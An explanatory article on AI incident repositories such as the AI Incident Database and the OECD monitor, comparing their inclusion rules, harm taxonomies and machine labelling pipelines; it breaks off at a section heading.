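# How AI incident taxonomies decide which harms get counted, and by whom

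## What an AI incident repository is and how an event becomes a record

An AI incident repository is a public, searchable collection of records about events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Researchers, companies and governments use them to learn what goes wrong once AI systems are in use. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain serious events to an authority, which does not have to publish the reports.

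Every AI incident repository has an inclusion rule, the test an event must pass to be recorded, and most have at least one taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting those events. The people who run the repositories disagree about both, so their counts of harm for the same year can differ widely.

### Basic terms

One case illustrates most of the terms in this section. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI transcription tool take notes at her first appointment with a urologist. The tool reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC covered the story in August 2026, and the AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1695.

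An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. The harm type is the category of damage, here psychological distress. The harmed party is whoever bears the damage. Green was a third party, meaning someone harmed without having used the system. The doctor was the end user, the person who works with the system directly. The failure mode is the technical or human fault behind the harm. Here, the tool made up a statement, and perhaps nobody checked the notes before they entered the record.

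Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur. For an AI medical scribe, it might be the number of appointments at which doctors use one. A repository gains a single record whether there is one false entry in a thousand appointments or one in ten million, so readers also need the number of appointments to calculate the harm rate, which is harmful events divided by exposure.

Some recorded events have not hurt anyone. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Hazards can be general dangers. In October 2026, for example, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had an entry for Apple's plan to warn Mac users about giving autonomous AI agents wide access to their data. A near miss is a more specific event, one that almost caused harm before a safeguard or luck prevented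 it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one from August 2025, when a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

### Models in aviation and computer security

Before 2020, people who wanted a record of AI failures kept their own lists. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) mentions collectors in technology, legal practice and reputation management who kept theirs in Google Docs or on GitHub. A developer looking for failures of a particular technology had to page through links. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning specialist, set up the AI Incident Database (AIID) to replace these lists. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, sponsored the project; its board includes representatives of both the companies and civil-society organisations. In the Partnership's launch post, *When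 AI Systems Fail*, McGregor thanked several list-keepers for contributing their lists. One of them, Charlie Pownall, developed his into the AIAAIC Repository.

McGregor took one model from aviation. Users of the US National Transportation Safety Board's database can filter events by aircraft, operator, weather, severity and phase of flight, and search the text of investigators' reports. Aviation authorities distinguish an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an incident, which substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns crew members while they put it out. Airlines therefore learn from events that hurt nobody, and McGregor partly credits this practice for the safety of flying. Deaths per passenger-mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a figure that can be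 calculated only with a measure of exposure, in this case passenger-miles.

The word "incident" changed meaning when it moved from aviation to AI. In aviation, a fire that the crew puts out before it damages anything is a textbook incident. McGregor applied the word both to harm that an AI system did in the real world and to harm that it "very nearly caused", which would include the AI equivalents of both that fire and one that burned the crew. The OECD's later definition requires actual harm, so the AI equivalent of the extinguished fire would be a hazard.

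The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list from computer security, a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number. It held 141,076 flaws by the end of 2020. The numbers let companies and researchers in any industry be sure they mean the same flaw, and other groups can add severity scores without altering the list. McGregor numbered AI incidents for the same purpose. Incident 3, for instance, groups 18 reports on the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. People disagree about how much of the fault was technical and how much was human, but any organisation can attach its own taxonomy to a numbered record without having to agree with anyone else's.

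Air accident records draw on flight logs and expert investigation. The AIID could not easily copy this and began with documents from the popular, trade and academic press. Journalists can interview an injured patient but seldom see a system's logs, so press accounts tend to describe the injury better than its cause.

### From event to record, and where a harm can vanish

For an event to become a record, somebody must first notice a harm and connect it to an AI system. A journalist, court, police force or company then writes about it. An editor, a volunteer or software finds the text and checks the event against the repository's inclusion rule. Several texts may describe the same event, so somebody has to group them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives March 2026 figures of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in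 the AIID, or about four reports per incident. Finally, a person or a language model labels the incident.

Harms that nobody reports never reach a repository. Even a well-reported harm can go uncounted because of the repository's inclusion rule or its taxonomy.

The Zoox near miss qualified for the AIID because the database's inclusion rule covers near harm. It would not have qualified under a rule modelled on the EU AI Act. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Other harms, such as the displacement of workers, build up across many events rather than occurring on a particular day, so there is no single incident to enter. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT),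 rates the severity of harm incident by incident, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that such a scale cannot capture these cumulative harms.

The same tracker shows how a taxonomy can leave a harm uncounted. Its scale began with ten harm types, which the team based on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The trial in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) still used ten. The scale now has thirteen, because the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Under the original ten, distress like Green's had no category of its own, so a chart of harms by type would not have shown it as distress, even though anyone could have read the record in the database.

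This second loss is easier to repair because somebody can go back and relabel the record, as MIT plans to do with the full set of AIID reports. An event that failed the inclusion rule has no record to relabel. A harm can also be missing from the charts because nobody applied the right label, even though the taxonomy has one. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every AIID record has its basic fields, such as the title, the date and the harmed parties, but most lack labels from the optional taxonomies.

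### What harm, to whom, and why

A taxonomy can record which harm occurred, who suffered it, and why the system failed. Incident 36, an early case in the AIID, shows how these differ. An image-recognition system in China detected a woman's face in a picture on the side of a bus, and she was publicly shamed for jaywalking. The harm was to her reputation, and she was a third party who had not used the system. The system failed because it mistook a picture of a person for an actual person. An engineer designing a self-driving car, McGregor's example of a reader who would benefit from the case, needs only the cause of the failure, while someone studying which groups AI systems harm doesn't need it.

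Sidhu and colleagues sort the existing taxonomies into those that classify causes and those that classify harms. The AIID hosts both the CSET scheme, which classifies harms, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave. Annotators mark each label in the second taxonomy as "known" or "potential", which is sensible when the evidence is a newspaper story. Records often have only a plain field for who bore the harm. The AIID has one for harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the OECD monitor has one for "affected stakeholders", with values such as workers, consumers and children.

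Answering one of the questions does not settle the others. As of 4 October 2026, the OECD monitor listed the harm type "reputational" for both a fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor and Google's suspension of a reward programme for reports of software flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. The stakeholder field distinguishes the two entries, listing "women" for the video and "business" and "workers" for the reward programme. A count by harm type alone would group damage to an actress's reputation with damage to the reputation of a company or some security researchers, since the label does not specify whose reputation suffered in the Google case.

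Sidhu and colleagues argue that a repository can usefully apply several taxonomies at once, because they help answer different questions. They consider conflicting definitions of an incident more harmful than conflicting taxonomies, because a legal definition determines what people are obliged to do, and jurisdictions must eventually reconcile their definitions.

### The main repositories compared

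The table sets the three public repositories beside the MIT tracker and the legal reporting regimes.

| Collection | Who runs it | Where events come from | Who labels them | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Public submissions and editors' own searches, mostly of news reports | Editors; outside groups add their own taxonomies | Incident numbers up to 1697 (19 September 2026) |
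| OECD monitor | OECD, with its expert group on AI incidents | News articles from around the world, through the news-tracking service Event Registry | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards together (5 December 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | Public reporting and submissions | Its editors and contributors | No current total available |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT; the firm Arcola AI built and runs the labelling software | The AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
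| Legal reporting | Authorities under EU, California and New York law | Reports from the developers themselves | The developer first, by deciding whether the event meets the legal definition | No public total available |

These totals count different things. The AIID figure is the highest incident number in use, which can exceed the number of incidents in the database (1,460 in spring 2026). The OECD total combines incidents and hazards, of which there were 9,218 and 5,312 in spring 2026. A hazard can be just a speech. One entry from October 2026 records a warning about superintelligent AI by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank. The same event can also have more than one entry, as with the fake video of Kapoor, which appears twice, on consecutive days. The MIT tracker contributes no events of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same incidents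 twice.

The collections also grow at very different speeds. The OECD monitor uses software to collect entries, and its total rose by about 1,560 between 4 October and 5 December 2026, or roughly 25 a day. The AIID, which relies on editors, added 148 incident numbers in May, June and July combined, fewer than the OECD monitor adds in a week at that rate. Atherton, who edits the AIID's roundups, warns against reading the AIID's batches as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

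### Four positions

The collections reflect four views of what should count and who should report it. The AIID's founders think a repository should accept any alleged harm or near harm and let competing taxonomies classify the same event. The OECD sets one definition of harm by international agreement and has software apply it to the world's news every day. AIAAIC classifies harm from the perspective of the people a system affects. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have covered only the most serious events and required reports from developers, who may be the only ones who know that something happened.

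They part on these points:

- whether an event counts before anyone has come to harm
- how grave the harm must be, and whether an allegation is enough
- whether journalists, the public or the developer should bring the event to light
- whether everyone should use one taxonomy, and whether people or language models should apply it
- whether damage to an organisation's reputation belongs in the same list as harm to people

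## The AI Incident Database: record any alleged harm and let several taxonomies classify it

In October 2020 a Scottish football club broadcast a match using an AI camera designed to follow the ball. The camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. The AIID lists the event as Incident 80, but it is debatable whether anyone was harmed. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) notes that some reasonable people would call it a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. The paper came from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, where annotators had by then spent a year labelling about 100 AIID incidents. They agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about harms that nobody can observe directly.

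The case for the AIID's approach starts from this disagreement. If careful people read the same reports and still differ over whether there was harm, a repository with one strict definition will exclude events that many of its readers consider harmful, leaving them no record to relabel. Accepting any credible allegation preserves the evidence, so each group of researchers can apply its own definition later.

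The same reasoning applies to the word "AI". Computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what it covers, so editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as they meet new cases. An early version of the database's "About" page encouraged people to submit any event they were unsure about, since the project was meant to reach a shared definition by working through examples.

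This approach needs human editors to decide where one event ends and the next begins, and to judge what the sources support, since a news story can overstate AI's role.

### The definition, word by word

The second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which contains the editors' current rules, treats an event as an AI incident if it involves "alleged harm or near harm" to "people, property, or the environment" and an AI system "is implicated".

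Because the database covers alleged harms, it accepts claims that nobody has proved. Editors need at least one source that supports the essential facts, but they do not rule on whether the source is right. They put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title and remove the word if a court or regulator formally finds a violation. A claim settled without an admission remains an allegation. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record.

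"Harm" covers physical and psychological injury, financial loss, property damage, reputational injury to a person or organisation, interference with civil liberties, and political and environmental damage. Less severe harms can qualify too, such as an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a law firm had to correct. Editors leave out ordinary inconveniences, including chatbot outages that thousands of users complain about, unless they had a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

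A case counts as a "near harm" only if the system helped start a chain of events that could easily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Editors therefore don't have to record every error that a system catches by itself, but the database also leaves out many examples of working safeguards that an engineer might want to study.

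The word "event" excludes forecasts, general criticism of a product and failures that stay inside a test. An invented legal citation in a private draft is not an incident, but it becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to an attack does not qualify either, but an incident occurs if somebody tries the attack on a real target and causes harm or nearly does.

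Editors loosely interpret the phrase "people, property, or the environment" in the definition. The field for harmed parties can contain a court, a company, or an abstract interest such as privacy or "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to know what is true). A fake video of an election candidate that leads to an official complaint counts as an incident because it harms the candidate's reputation or the political process.

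Editors decide whether a system "is implicated" by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned. A voice-cloning tool that works perfectly is implicated in a fraud if the fraudster relied on it. But if a company gathers employee data for an AI project and exposes it through badly configured access controls, the incident falls outside the database because AI was only the purpose of the project.

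### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

An incident is the editors' own short account of an event, usually a paragraph of about 500 characters, to which they attach every report, or source document, about that event. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing incident. They also don't create a new incident for a lawsuit, recall or apology, because events that led to the most legal action would then be counted several times.

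The database calls a hazard or vulnerability an "issue" when no qualifying event has occurred. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe many issues as "incidents waiting to happen". They planned to align the category with the OECD's hazards.

A "variant" is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors need this category because a widely used translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and they do not have time to write up each case. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors normally link the two records as related instead. They can also give a repeat event its own incident number when merging would hide a distinct victim, place or official response.

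These decisions strongly affect the totals. In mid-November 2026, the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used AI voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people (Incident 1824), a doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon promoting a parasite remedy (Incident 1819), and a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone (Incident 1825). Each adds one to the count. Editors may also record a whole campaign and one of its parts as separate incidents if both would be useful to look up, so a single fake video can contribute to two records.

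### Cases that strain the rules

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database for patterns that made editing difficult. One was uncertainty about when an incident began and ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (Incident 101), the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and just as hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. The editors count the whole affair as one incident, though counting one for each family would also be defensible.

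Influence campaigns raise a similar problem. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own record because journalists reported enough about that one video. The editors recorded an alleged Russian disinformation effort in Latin America as a whole, because journalists tend to cover individual episodes as part of a larger story and leave out the details that a separate record needs.

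It is also hard to tell whether one incident repeats another when news stories lack technical detail, as they often do. Two crashes of the same car model may have different causes, such as sudden braking in one and a misread stop sign in the other. Incident 711 is about a US regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Some harms show up only across a population. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately pushed election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, although the effect on political debate could be serious. In 2024 the editors chose to index such cases, but under the 2026 guide, editors should treat a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifiable events. An editor applying that rule today might well file the YouTube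 finding as an issue, which would remove it from the incident count.

The last difficulty is missing knowledge. Outsiders seldom know how a system works, and sometimes nobody can find out, for instance because a company never kept the logs or someone destroyed them. Even with complete logs, nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would not remove these gaps, so the people who label incidents should record their uncertainty.

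### The CSET taxonomy: what harm, and to whom

Hoffmann and Frase designed the CSET AI Harm Framework as a common core that other groups can adapt to their own data. AI harm exists only when all four of these elements are present:

- an entity, which can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product or the natural environment
- a harm event or a harm issue that the entity experienced
- a direct link from that harm to the behaviour of the AI, without which the harm would not have occurred
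- an AI system, which each group must define for itself

Some AIID incidents fail this test. In Incident 31, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. CSET does not count this as AI harm, since the train's AI functions had nothing to do with the crash. CSET also excludes a formula for estimating kidney function that understated the risk to Black patients for decades. The formula did harm, but CSET's definition of AI leaves out fixed statistical rules. A team studying all kinds of algorithms could use the same records and include it.

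The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and later verify it. Hoffmann and Frase suggest
categories of harm to health or physical safety, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property or the natural environment. For intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, they suggest detrimental content (such as hate speech and misinformation), bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. Both lists have an "other" category and allow additions. One incident can involve both kinds of harm, as the Dutch scandal did with families' debts (tangible) and the harsher treatment of people with a second nationality (intangible).

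The split is meant to separate harms that people identify consistently from those they argue about. For example, a doctor can confirm a broken arm weeks later, but a child may be distressed by a violent video without crying, and there may be nothing to verify afterwards.

The framework also separates harm that occurred, a "harm event", from harm that reasonably could have occurred, a "harm issue". Near misses are issues in which harm was imminent. For example, a self-driving car might fail to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, harm was not imminent, but it is still an issue because the same fault could hurt somebody another day.

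CSET simplified the framework when it built its taxonomy for the AIID. Press reports rarely contain enough detail to separate actual from potential intangible harm, so annotators do not record the difference. They look for three intangible harms of special interest: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights, liberties or democratic norms. Privacy violations, psychological harm and reputational damage have no category of their own. The harmed party must be specific and potentially identifiable for tangible harm, but for intangible harm it can be a group that shares some characteristic.

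Two CSET annotators classify every incident independently, and colleagues then review the results. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how much the definition of harm affects the counts. Of all the incidents CSET annotated, 15 were in education, but only 6 of those met its definition of AI harm. In transport and storage, 21 of 28 did. The numbers are small, but the definition also changes how sectors rank. Education ties with health and social work in one list and falls below it in the other.

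### Goals, Methods, and Failures: why the system went wrong

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes that CSET's scheme mostly leaves aside. Nikiforos Pittaras of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit behind the AIID, developed it with Sean McGregor. As Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain, it has three axes:

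- the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition
- the methods and technologies inside it, such as a transformer neural network
- the technical causes of failure, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after the system has learned from old data

Annotators work through the axes in that order because press reports nearly always reveal the goal, sometimes the method and seldom the cause. For Incident 72, a translation case, the annotator first identifies the goal from the reports. The annotator then chooses a likely method based on the reports, the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and expert knowledge of translation systems. To choose likely causes, the annotator narrows the search to earlier incidents that share the method and considers their labeled causes along with the reports, the goal and the same technical knowledge.

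Using old labels as evidence for new ones can spread mistakes. If an early annotator guesses wrongly why translation systems fail, later annotators may repeat the guess and make it look well supported. The taxonomy partly guards against this by having annotators attach the passage of text that supports each label and mark the label as "known" or "potential". They can also explain their reasoning in a comment. The AI Incident Database's page for the taxonomy, *GMF*, defines "known" labels as those that almost certainly apply and "potential" labels as those that probably do. Later reviewers can promote or demote a label as evidence arrives.

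Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, which made up 12.4% of the database at the time. Annotators marked 51% of their labels as only potential. They assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, even though outsiders know least about the causes.

The current label counts suggest that causes marked "known" tend to be less specific than those marked "potential". Annotators have marked "generalization failure" as known in 68 incidents and as potential in 24. That label means little more than that the system failed in a situation it should have handled, which a newspaper reader can often see. The most common potential causes are more specific diagnoses, such as a limited dataset or underfitting (a model too simple for its task), which would tell an engineer more but are less certain.

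GMF is also limited in scope. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake has not failed technically, so there may be no failure cause to label. This limit matters more as misuse makes up more of the record. Malicious use is the largest risk domain in MIT's separate set of machine-generated labels.

### Who decides which taxonomies to host

In 2021, in the AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor invited readers to write their own taxonomy for inclusion alongside CSET's, partly to correct for biases in the data. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) makes entry harder. It has seven principles:

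- relevance to the incidents or hazards in the database, without substantially duplicating an existing taxonomy
- credibility, with expert classifiers, a documented method and preferably peer review
- practicality, meaning a manageable number of categories with definitions clear enough to settle disputes
- neutrality, which rules out political bias, promotion of a vendor's products and categories that blame the parties involved
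- maintenance, with a preference for groups that will keep labelling new incidents and have already labelled the applicable ones
- compatible licensing
- a machine-readable format that others can ideally map to other major taxonomies

Most of these principles are sensible and routine, but two of them limit how far taxonomies can compete. If two teams' taxonomies cover the same subject but define harm differently, the second could look like a duplicate. And a taxonomy built to show which companies are responsible for harm would probably fail the neutrality test, although some readers would find it the most useful.

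The policy does not name the people who make the decision or describe a vote. It gives an email address and states that people with an ongoing commitment to classifying incidents may be invited to join the decision process. According to the early "About" page, contributors of code, research and other work managed the database, and its board of voting members included Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy. CSET supplied the first taxonomy, and the database's founder co-wrote GMF. The two main human-applied taxonomies therefore came from people close to the project, so rival views of harm have not competed entirely openly.

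### Does plurality produce numbers anyone can compare?

No hosted taxonomy covers the whole database. The latest totals for CSET's current edition and for GMF date from 2024, when the database held a little over 750 incidents. The table compares these totals with the 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026, assuming that neither team has added many labels since 2024.

| Taxonomy | Incidents labelled | Share of 1,460 |
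|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition (2021) | 100 | 7% |
| CSET, current edition | 214 (2024) | 15% |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | 188 (2024) | 13% |
| MIT risk taxonomies | 988 (August 2026) | 68% |

The MIT figure, from the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, is much higher because a language model assigned the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool used.

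Critics can fairly object that several partial taxonomies don't add up to one usable set of statistics. A legislator might want to know whether AI systems more often cause financial loss or discrimination, and which technical faults lead to each. CSET's labels could address the first question and GMF's the second, but each set covers a minority of incidents, and the two may not cover the same ones. The samples may also be out of date. The most common known goals in GMF are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. In the broader MIT set, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 incidents, the second-largest category after lack of capability or robustness.

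The editors' main reply is that they never meant the database to be a census. Paeth and colleagues describe CSET's labels as an illustration of what annotation can do, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure. A company's tally can change without any new incident when an editor merges two duplicate names. The editors hope people will use the database to stop failures from recurring. A developer of a translation tool, for example, can find the relevant past failures as long as those few records are labeled well.

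Hoffmann and Frase also argue that a common framework would make repositories easier to compare. Their totals already differ, often for reasons nobody can trace. If each group documents how it adapted the framework, others can see where two sets of labels match and combine those parts. That could help two teams that both record financial loss, for example, but incidents that neither team has read would still have no labels.

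The reply therefore works for people who want to look up cases, but not for those who want to compare categories. Hoffmann and Frase want harm data to reveal trends and help policymakers set priorities, and a partial set of labels is weak evidence for either. CSET and GMF annotators could address this without labelling every incident. If both groups labelled the same 200 incidents, drawn at random, they could estimate each category's share of the database to within about seven percentage points and see which harms go with which faults. CSET has already labelled more incidents than that. The estimates would still describe only the events that reached the AIID, which depend heavily on what journalists cover and what people submit.

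## The OECD monitor: fix the definition of harm by agreement and count worldwide by machine

Two governments cannot pool their figures on AI harm if they define an incident differently. The AIID leaves that problem to its users. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, instead starts with a single definition that their governments have agreed on.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that regulators in different countries need the same reference points before they can work together on a risk. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) adds that governments should agree on a common format before they set up national reporting schemes, because aligning those schemes afterwards would be expensive.

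Governments also have reason to want a count that does not depend on volunteers. The AIID's totals depend partly on what its editors choose to research, whereas software can scan news from dozens of countries every morning and process each story the same way.

The OECD's definition has a political standing that a nonprofit's cannot easily match. Officials and outside experts deliberated for more than 18 months. According to *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the group drew on a review of over 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, and took comments from business, trade unions and civil society. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, and Heather Frase, who co-wrote the CSET framework, gave feedback. A committee of member governments approved the text in March 2024.

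### Four classes of harm

Under the definition, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the way critical infrastructure is managed and operated
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
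- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda's notes make these classes broader than they look. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, so the distress of Rebecca Green, the patient with the false drug claim in her medical record, would fall in the first class. Misuse of a system counts as use. Harm can also occur before anyone uses a system, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected work. Countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure can put damage to elections in the second class, and others can treat it as harm to communities. The notes place damage to a person's reputation under rights and damage to an organisation's reputation under property.

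The word "indirectly" admits cases that CSET would reject, because CSET's framework requires a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. But the OECD requires actual harm, while the AIID accepts alleged harm. This difference is smaller in practice because news stories are often about allegations. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed as an incident the Indian actress Urvashi Rautela's claim that an AI company had used her name and image without permission. The software's stated reason for treating the harm as real was that she was seeking damages.

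### Hazards, serious incidents and disasters

The OECD defines an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the four harms as an AI hazard. Perset and Aranda put near misses in this category, so the Zoox robotaxi that stopped near oncoming traffic is an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD's definition.

A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Several smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A "serious hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

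The agreement doesn't set a threshold for "serious." Perset and Aranda leave that to each jurisdiction, along with the choice of which incidents and hazards to address. Two governments could therefore adopt the same text and still produce totals that aren't comparable.

"Plausibly" has no threshold either. Of the 20 newest entries in the OECD's *AIM* on 5 December 2026, 12 were hazards. They included warnings about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. The definition arguably allows this, since Perset and Aranda include risks that could lead to incidents. But counting such warnings means the number of hazards rises when prominent people give more speeches warning about AI.

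### Harm types in the annex and in the monitor

The four classes determine whether an event counts. Perset and Aranda's annex has a separate list of seven harm types for sorting events. The live monitor divides physical harm into death and injury and adds "other", so users can filter by nine options. The table matches both lists to the four classes, following Perset and Aranda's notes where they specify a match.

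| Class in the definition | Harm types in the annex | Filter options in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Physical; psychological | Physical (death); physical (injury); psychological |
| Critical infrastructure | Public interest | Public interest |
| Rights | Human and fundamental rights; reputational | Human rights; reputational |
| Property, communities or the environment | Economic or financial, including property; environmental; reputational; public interest | Economic/property; environmental; reputational; public interest |
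| No matching class | None | Other |

### How the monitor turns news into records

The OECD has used the following procedure since November 2024:

1. The news-tracking service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
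2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models repeat this process on the text of each article. The event takes whichever label is most common among its articles, and drops out if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
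4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity, country and affected stakeholders. It works from the event's top three articles, each from a different outlet, with outlets ranked within their own country.
5. Software converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing records with the most similar embeddings. o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new record.

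The last step measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*, or (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two summaries can score highly whether they describe the same crash or similar crashes in different cities, so a language model makes the final decision.

The vote in step 3 can turn an incident into a hazard. Suppose a robotaxi injures a cyclist and three outlets cover it. If one describes the injury and the other two mostly discuss whether robotaxis are safe, the models may label those two articles as hazards. The event would then be classified as a hazard, although the cyclist was hurt. The vote protects against a single sensational article, but it measures what most of the coverage is about, so it can miss a harm that only one well-informed reporter describes.

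The model fills in the fields only once, when the event enters the monitor. If the cyclist died a week later, the harm type would presumably still be "injury". The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so stories about the death could well start a second record.

Step 5 also misses some duplicates. On 4 December 2026 the monitor had two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000. Both attributed the fall to fears that AI would help break Bitcoin's cryptography, but one had the harm type "economic/property" and the other had none.

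The monitor publishes the software's reasons for each label, so anyone can compare them with the definition. In one entry, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated photos. This near miss is a hazard under the definition, but the software labelled it an incident, even while describing the harm as "narrowly averted". Another entry labelled an incident covers an allegation that US officials obstructed investigations into AI chip smuggling, although no AI system had done anything in that case.

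The software has also listed helpful technology as dangerous. In June 2026 the OECD's *AIM* listed as hazards a system that alerts lifeguards to possible drownings in German swimming pools and an app by Mexican students that identifies areas at risk of forest fires. One reason given for labelling the pool system a hazard was that it "could plausibly lead to preventing harm", which reverses the definition of a hazard. Explanations from September and December mention a "Beneficial Use" class that is missing from the published procedure, so the OECD may have changed the software to screen out such stories.

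### Ten a day or thirty?

The OECD's account of its method gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards the monitor finds each day. A summary table lists around 10, drawn from about 1,000 AI-related events, while a note below it gives an average of 30. An earlier version of the page already had both figures, so the 30 is not simply a recent update.

The monitor's running total suggests that the true number lies in between. It stood at about 16,133 on 29 June 2026, 17,991 on 29 September and 19,660 on 5 December. It therefore grew by an average of about 20 a day between the first two dates and 25 a day between the last two.

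The OECD does not explain the discrepancy. The lower figure may date from the procedure's early months, and the higher one may count events before the software merges duplicates. The running total is an imperfect check, because the OECD has been relabelling records from before November 2024, when it used older machine-learning methods, and this could add or remove entries. Any annual estimate depends on which daily figure is used. Ten a day would be 3,650 a year and thirty would be 10,950, while the average from June to December implies about 8,100.

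### The common reporting framework

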